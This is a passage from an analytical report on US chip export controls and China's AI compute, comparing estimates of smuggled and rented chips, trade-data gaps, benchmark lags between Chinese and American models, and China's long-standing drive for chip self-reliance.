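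The other estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips. These ranges allow totals from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million, although the simulation rarely draws both low ends or both high ends together.

| Method | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 90 percent range |
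|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower because Epoch averages the two simulations, so an error in one tends to offset an error in the other. That works only if the errors are unrelated. Both methods use press investigations, and some cases appear in both, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the combined range.

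ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is close to Epoch's, and the two are even closer when measured in number of chips, because much of the difference comes from Epoch's assumption that smugglers moved more Blackwells. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS one. Like Curveball's reports, the estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

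Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions on Epoch's list. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of the servers the front company ordered went to China, but they give a value only for those that reached it in April and May 2025, $510 million. News of this case led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

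The other case, involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, is less certain. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for substantially all of the rest, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, Epoch's list of diversions shrinks by about 40 percent.

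Data centre capacity can be used to check where servers are without relying on anyone's word. A company in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. That makes it hard to believe the servers stayed in Thailand, though it does not show where they went.

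Documented cases add up to far less than any of these estimates. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study of public records for the research organisation C4ADS, found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese procurement records and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. Kondi says these totals almost certainly understate the true volume. In October 2026 Malaysia announced that it had intercepted a single shipment worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Such finds prove that smuggling happens, but the amount found depends mostly on how hard somebody looked.

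Researchers have also detected traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwells to China, so a trace suggests that a developer got access to some. It does not show how many chips the developer used, or whether they were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 and about 3 percent of the world's. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Given the global share, that may be a fair description of Nvidia's business. Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for numbers when he testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026,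 but they did not get them, according to CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

### The gap in the trade statistics

The largest recent claim comes from SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) says the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China.

The claim is in gigawatts, so it must be converted into chips before it can be compared with the others. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes one kilowatt per chip, which gives 1.5 million chips. But a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so if the 1.5 gigawatts include this overhead, the number falls to 750,000. A Blackwell B200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so 1.5 million of them would equal 3.75 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's total for China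 from every source. If the chips were all H100s, which draw 700 watts each, and the figure included the overhead, there would be about 1.1 million. Even this is well above Epoch's median, though SemiAnalysis also counts shipments in 2026.

Public trade data provide part of the evidence. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues find that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China.

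That ratio does not show what kind of servers were shipped. If Taiwan ships $100 million worth of servers directly and $7.4 billion worth arrive through other countries, the ratio is 75 whether the servers contain AI chips or ordinary processors. Nanos and colleagues accept that mismatches are normal and that the customs category includes ordinary servers. An earlier Tom's Hardware article on the same trade, *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, noted that customs codes alone cannot distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop.

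Prices are better evidence. Servers linked to Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, calculated by dividing the value of shipments by the number of units. That is far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one with eight of Nvidia's best chips. The average jumped in 2026 and is now higher than for servers that go to the United States. The firm infers at least $11 billion of AI chips in 2026 from such figures.

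Fifty AI servers at $800,000 each and fifty ordinary ones at $20,000 each would also average $410,000. Such a mix would distort an estimate of the number of AI servers but barely change an estimate of their value, since the ordinary servers make up only about 2 percent of the total value. Licensed sales are a bigger problem. Grunewald's 40,000 H200s would fill 5,000 servers and could account for up to about $2 billion if they arrived by the same routes.

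False labelling biases the count in the other direction, because servers declared as something else do not appear in the statistics for servers. The documents for the shipment that Malaysia intercepted described the servers as electric components. Selling these chips is legal within China, so importers have less reason to deceive Chinese customs, and China's import figures are probably more reliable than its neighbours' export figures.

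The public figures still support only part of the claim. At $400,000 for eight chips, $11 billion buys 220,000 chips. These would draw about 0.2 gigawatts, or 0.4 with the data centre's overhead, while SemiAnalysis reports 1.5. Shipments from earlier years would add to the total, and Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. But readers must rely on the firm's private sources for most of the total.

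SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its claim. The article's charts come from the firm's paid products, and the text directs readers to subscribe to them, so a startling number helps the firm sell subscriptions. The claim may still be right, and both Epoch and CSIS use the firm's estimates in their own work. But outsiders cannot check the private data, and the firm's description of the public data as "infallible" is a reason for caution.

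A narrower comparison gives a smaller and firmer estimate. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 chips. This estimate covers only one route over two years, and the data are consistent with smuggling but don't prove it.

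### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk began with data centres abroad that Chinese companies are known to use, the largest being one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. A few have confirmed chip counts, and ChinaTalk estimated a range for the rest from contracts and news reports. Its simulation then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered data centres. The size of this multiplier is a judgement, as it was for smuggling. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

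Another approach is to set upper and lower limits on how much China rents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, so China cannot be renting more than that. The lower limit comes from confirmed news reports. The upper limit is sound, but it is nearly nine times ChinaTalk's median, so it rules out very little. The licences that the United States has required for large rentals since November 2026 may give officials better records.

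ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. One of its readers objected that the delay should not matter and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, because the heavy traffic in training passes between chips in the same data centre, so the developer's distance from it makes little difference.

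Rental also complicates comparisons between countries, because Epoch's ownership data list each chip under its owner, not its user. Suppose American companies own 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies own 2 million, a ratio of 7 to 1. If the Chinese companies rent 1 million of the American chips, the ratio of compute in use is 13 to 3, or about 4 to 1. Both ratios are valid, but an analyst who compares the chips American companies own with the chips Chinese companies use will count the rented chips twice.

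### National totals and the largest cluster

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025. For China it gives 4.6 million in one place and 4.8 million in another. The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the components add up to 4.59 million: 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei chips.

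The projection left out smuggled and rented chips, but it was too high for some of the chips it included. ChinaTalk later counted about 1.5 million H20s and 1.25 million Huawei chips. More importantly, CSIS counted an H20 as one accelerator, the same as a chip several times as powerful, and acknowledged that the real gap in compute was wider than 3 to 1. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1.

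A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second) at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit calculations and two in 8-bit ones, while CSIS uses four, which assumes the chip can skip some of the work. Depending on which rate is used, the official total could equal 1.6 million, 800,000 or 400,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, 1.8 million, is close to the highest of these. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own data on Chinese systems, which cover only verified systems, as a lower bound.

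ChinaTalk also published an estimate by a second analyst, who worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Because the two analysts worked separately, their agreement is better support than the agreement among the smuggling estimates. The match is still partly luck, because the uncertainties are large. ChinaTalk claims to be confident only to within a factor of ten.

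Even the American side of the comparison is inexact. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch found in April 2026 that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from another category. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total, more than Epoch's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China.

All these totals also go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, shipments of Google's TPUs came to 2 million H100-equivalents, over twice what Epoch expects from Huawei in the whole year.

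CSIS gives more weight to the compute that one Chinese laboratory can concentrate than to any national total. When it made its projection, the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 GPUs. CSIS thought China could already match this and could probably keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 GPUs. On paper, even the low end of ChinaTalk's range is several times what such a cluster needs.

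But chips scattered among many owners do not form a single cluster. One dealer in smuggled chips told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. Huawei and Nvidia chips run different software, which makes it hard to combine them in one training run. A company also cannot easily combine the chips it owns at home with those it rents in Malaysia.

Evidence from one large site is less favourable to China than CSIS expected. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That gap of about 14 to 1 is twice as wide as the gap in national totals. However, Horinger runs on Ascend chips, and a Chinese developer may have access to a stronger cluster of Nvidia chips elsewhere. CSIS also reports that Chinese developers are training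 models across several data centres at once. If they can do this efficiently, one laboratory can use more computing power than the largest data centre holds.

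## Testing Chinese AI models against American ones

Compute matters to the strategic contest only if developers use it to build better models or to put those models to wider use. Testing the models is easier than counting the chips, because many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models. Testers usually report how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. The CIA's analysts also reported lags for Soviet computers, but they matched products instead of test scores. The lags that testers published in 2026 range from two to eight months.

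### How a score becomes a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving maths problems or fixing bugs in real software, that testers give to every model. The best models soon solve nearly all of any one benchmark, so testers combine many benchmarks into an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale, so testers can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

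In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026 and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

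Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind closed models when it came out on 1 December. Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia makes, so a lag of nearly six months can arise without export controls.

A small difference in score can change the lag a lot, because the leading score rises in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 150 from January until July, when a new one scores 158. A Chinese model that scores 151 in August is one month behind, because the July model was the first to reach 151. If the Chinese model had scored 149, it would be seven months behind.

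This may explain a discrepancy in Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the leading score rises by about 14 points a year, and at that pace a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months.

The scores also have wide margins of error. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on the same index, with a range from 141.0 to 147.2. In Epoch AI's figures from that time, American models passed 144.6 in April 2025, which makes the lag seven and a half months. A score of 147.2 would make it five or six months, and a score of 141.0 would make it more than eleven.

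### Why testers disagree

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the values for each model's ability and each task's difficulty that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and maths. In April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

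In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. The two suites of tests differ most on tasks that developers can't prepare for. On three contests of advanced school maths, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. Scores this close to the maximum leave the models little room to differ. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps secret, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

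The solutions to public benchmarks can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to the style of the questions. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

CAISI is not neutral either. It belongs to the same department as the agency that writes the export controls, and NIST, its parent body, describes it as central to efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, but outsiders can't check a secret test, and weighting the five subjects differently would give a different lag.

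Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now also called Z.ai). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to a six-month-old American model and similar in cybersecurity to a four-month-old one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used another measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
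|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mozilla, open and closed models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2 months at release |

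Every drop towards the bottom of the table also involves a change of model, tester or method, so the drops may not be a trend.

A single score also doesn't show how much a model's ability varies between tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 60 for the best American model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A week later the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control on about 20 of them on average, and K3 on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of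 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. These results matter more than the three-point difference for a policy about military uses.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 percent. Percentages mean little on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, which is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 to every score, the gap would shrink to 20 percent without any change in the models.

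### DeepSeek as evidence

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s and would have taken about eight weeks. DeepSeek reported in a *Nature* paper in September 2025 that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

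R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, on many published tests. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value. To critics of the chip controls, R1 seemed to prove that the controls had failed, because a small Chinese company had nearly caught up for a few million dollars, using chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy American rules. Some critics added that the controls had backfired, because scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient.

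Defenders replied that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's own report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes the cost of buying the chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips.

The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls left a large gap, but weak evidence about the later rules, because chips bought under the old ones kept working.

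Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly decline. Amodei supports the controls and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* shows a similar lag. It scores V3 at 94.1 on a combined scale and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, at 95.5.

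Neither side could say what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If the controls kept DeepSeek from matching o1 sooner or beating it, they had an effect, regardless of how good R1 was.

DeepSeek's later models give no sign that the company was about to overtake American developers. R1 was 130 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind on Epoch's index, and V4 Pro was eight months behind in CAISI's tests. These figures come from three different scales, so they don't prove that DeepSeek fell further behind. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 says the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek trained it with less compute. By the summer of 2026, Zhipu and Moonshot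 had both released models stronger than DeepSeek's.

### How long a lag should a shortage of compute cause?

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given result, because they find better training methods and better data. If the requirement falls by a factor of E each year, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute can match the rival's present model once the requirement has fallen tenfold. The lag L in years is given by

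E^L = 10, so L = log 10 / log E

If E is 3, L is 1/0.477, or about 2.1 years.

A tenfold shortage of compute is realistic. Ho (2026) reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Threefold is close to an older estimate of 2.83 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3, but it measures a different quantity, the falling price of running models. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a more recent estimate for training of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The lag would be one year at 10, more than three years at 2, and about seven months at 50. Most of the lags testers measured are shorter than any of these.

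R1 is an extreme case. Ho gives its training compute as about a tenth of o1's, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Efficiency alone could make up a tenfold shortage in 130 days only if the compute needed fell about 640-fold a year.

Part of the difference comes from the formula, which holds the follower's compute fixed. If its compute grows by a factor of G each year, it catches up with a given model sooner. The follower may also save a factor of D by copying methods or learning from the leader's models. With a shortage of S, the formula becomes

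L = log(S / D) / log(E × G)

The values of D and G in this table are invented.

| Shortage S | Saving D | Efficiency E | Growth G | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 25 months |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 months |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 months |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 5 months |

A faster rate of progress and a threefold saving are enough to lower the prediction to what testers observe. Growth in compute may have mattered less, at least in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1, released in January, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, took almost the same training compute, yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly 6 points higher.

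Other estimates of E could close the gap without any saving. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A rate of 60× per year implies a lag of under seven months. But this argument is partly circular, because a model that caught up with little compute by learning from a rival's output would itself raise the estimated rate.

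The lag may also be longer than the formula gives. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some of the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one comparison that Ho describes, a newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a small experiment and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. A laboratory short of compute would therefore benefit less from such an improvement, even if it knew exactly how the improvement worked.

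The formula also shows that the controls might have only a small effect on the lag. If they doubled the shortage from fivefold to tenfold, with E at 10 and no growth in compute, the lag would grow by 3.6 months. That is less than the six-month difference between CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates of the lag for a single model.

### Copying and distillation

Followers can copy because much of what the leaders discover becomes public or moves with researchers who change jobs. Ho notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But American laboratories can read Chinese papers too, and Ho doubts that copying gives followers anything close to a tenfold advantage.

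Distillation favours the follower more clearly. A developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. According to Ho, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way. About 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and nobody outside the companies can easily measure how much the data helped.

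DeepSeek used distillation to train a smaller open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. The Qwen model scored 94 percent on a maths benchmark, close to R1's 97, but 62 percent on difficult science questions, against R1's 72. The smallest Qwen model trained this way scored only 34 percent on the science questions. Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

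The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain part of Kimi K3's uneven record. This is plausible because American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so a rival has fewer answers on that subject to copy.

If much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models, the gap between them depends on access to those models as well as on chips. American companies could widen the gap by blocking suspicious accounts, even if China's compute stayed the same. Until they do, a control that halves a Chinese laboratory's compute may barely affect its models' scores.

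### Unreleased models and older gaps

Public comparisons leave out unreleased models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, a comparison of public models would have missed the most capable model. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. If they delay releases for safety reasons, the public gap will shrink without any progress in China. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they have less compute to train them.

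GPT-4 is also a reason not to credit the whole gap to the controls. OpenAI completed it two months before the first chip rules, so the United States already had a lead that the controls can't have caused. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, so it has no data from before the controls for comparison.

The gap has not obviously grown since then. Ho tentatively attributes this to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which has not changed much either. He thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building far larger data centres while the controls hold Chinese developers back.

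### Serving customers

A test needs only enough chips to run one copy of a model, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia hardware it had rented. A company with millions of customers needs far more chips, so signs that it is struggling to meet demand may reveal a shortage that does not show up in benchmark scores.

Suppose an American developer has 500,000 chips and a Chinese one has 100,000, and each needs 60,000 to serve its customers. That leaves the American company 440,000 for research and training and the Chinese company 40,000. The American company has 5 times as many chips in total, but 11 times as many for research and training. The Chinese company can keep more chips for that work only by turning customers away.

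Some Chinese AI companies have rationed access to their models. In February 2025, as R1 drew huge numbers of users, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to software developers for almost three weeks because its servers were short of capacity. It then offered discounts of up to 75 percent at quiet hours. In January 2026 Zhipu cut daily sales of new subscriptions to its coding service to a fifth of their earlier level. But Anthropic also imposed weekly limits on its heaviest users in 2025, so rationing alone isn't evidence that export controls are limiting Chinese companies. Comparing how many requests Chinese and American companies turn away would be more useful, but neither side publishes those figures.

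Prices are harder to interpret. Scarce chips should make a model expensive to use, yet Chinese models are generally cheap. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. A low price may reflect an efficient design, or a company willing to lose money to gain market share. The discount seems to have shrunk. At its launch, R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, against $60 for o1. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the closed leader. Scarce compute could be one cause and larger models another. According to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights that make up a model), about four times as many as R1.

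When a Chinese model has open weights, an American company can run it in its own data centre without using any of China's compute. The popularity of Chinese models abroad is therefore poor evidence that China has enough chips. A developer that lacks the chips to serve foreign customers also has a good reason to release its weights so that others can serve them.

A delayed release can also be a sign of shortage. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips had held up R1's successor, planned for May. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark gap because it connects a particular delay to a lack of suitable hardware. However, the report rests on unnamed sources, and Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, so some of the delay was due to Beijing's policy.

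### What Chinese developers say

Developers know their own chip shortages better than outsiders do, but they have reasons to misstate them. They may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a disappointing model or to seek subsidies or permission to import chips, or understate it to support their share price. In 2025 the president of Tencent told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models.

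In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He estimated a 20 percent chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

Ho quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, as telling the same conference that "the gap is actually widening". Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong that week, when a founder would normally want to sound confident, so the admission is more credible than most. But the remark is about the gap in ability and doesn't show how much of it comes from a lack of chips.

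## What China would have done without the controls

The share of the gap in AI that comes from a lack of chips depends on what Chinese companies would have bought and built without the controls. Both sides of the debate accept that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. They disagree about how much the controls sped up the industry's development and whether Chinese chips will replace foreign ones soon enough to matter.

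### Three views of the policy

Supporters argue that the controls hold back China's compute when it matters most. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories could buy the stronger chips. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and other democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened the controls, disrupted the distillation of American models and adopted AI faster. In the other, Chinese developers are near the frontier because the United States either did nothing more or relaxed the controls.

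The urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Laboratories already use models to write code. Rhodium Group thinks that models able to build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be near. If such models give the leading country a decisive advantage, a delay of a few months could determine which country wins. Some supporters also think such AI is so dangerous that American companies should slow down, but believe the United States can risk this only if China slows down too.

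CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the best case that the controls backfire. For decades Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred the better foreign ones. The controls gave them their own reason to switch, because a foreign supplier might be cut off at any time. Their orders now bring Chinese chipmakers the revenue and experience that subsidies alone did not.

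Under the controls, American companies lose sales that would have paid for research. The technology think tank ITIF (2025) argues that China only needs chips good enough to replace imports, not the world's best. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Opponents also argue that the United States loses leverage over China as China becomes less dependent on it (see, for instance, CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*).

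*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) takes a third view, arguing that the controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home.

Chinese officials credit the country's progress to its own efforts. Hu and Liu (2026), in *How the US uses chip curbs*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quote the foreign ministry's Mao Ning as saying that this progress "relies on independent innovation and open cooperation". The Commerce Ministry warned that tougher bills before Congress would disrupt the world's chip supply chains. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, predicted that investigations of Nvidia would make it harder for American firms to export any high technology. Beijing has reason to call the controls futile whether or not they are hurting it.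 Its actions are more informative, but mixed. It objects to the controls, yet it has kept out most of the H200s that the United States agreed to sell.

### Self-reliance before 2022

China's plans are much older than the present controls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A long-range science plan calls for self-sufficiency in semiconductors |
| 2014 | A national chip plan sets up a state investment fund of $26.1 billion |
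| 2015 | The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 sets targets for replacing imports |
| April 2018 | The United States restricts chip sales to ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker |
| 2019 | The United States restricts Huawei and persuades the Netherlands to stop an extreme ultraviolet machine from going to SMIC |
| December 2020 | The United States adds SMIC to the Entity List |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and tools cover the whole country |

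The size of the 2014 fund comes from Contrary Research, and most of the other dates from CSIS's study of the equipment industry. The 2015 roadmap called for Chinese firms, by 2025, to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20–14 nanometre processes and to make their own immersion lithography machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet type. It called for them to make extreme ultraviolet machines by 2030. Beijing had therefore planned to replace extreme ultraviolet machines, the most important in the dispute, four years before China lost access to them.

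FDD, a think tank that favours the controls, concludes in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that self-reliance is long-standing Communist Party doctrine and not a response to American policy. The record supports the first claim better than the second. Xi Jinping and other leaders treated the ZTE case as a turning point. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said in May 2018 that China's advanced mobile payments would do little to help it compete without Chinese chips and operating systems. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry, and YMTC began removing American technology the following year.

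Part of China's response to American controls came before October 2022, which complicates any comparison of the periods before and after that date. Chinese companies had seen what happened to ZTE and Huawei and already distrusted American suppliers. An evaluation of all the controls since 2018 should count that early response against them, but an evaluation of only the 2022 rules should not, because the distrust would have remained without those rules.

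### What changed afterwards

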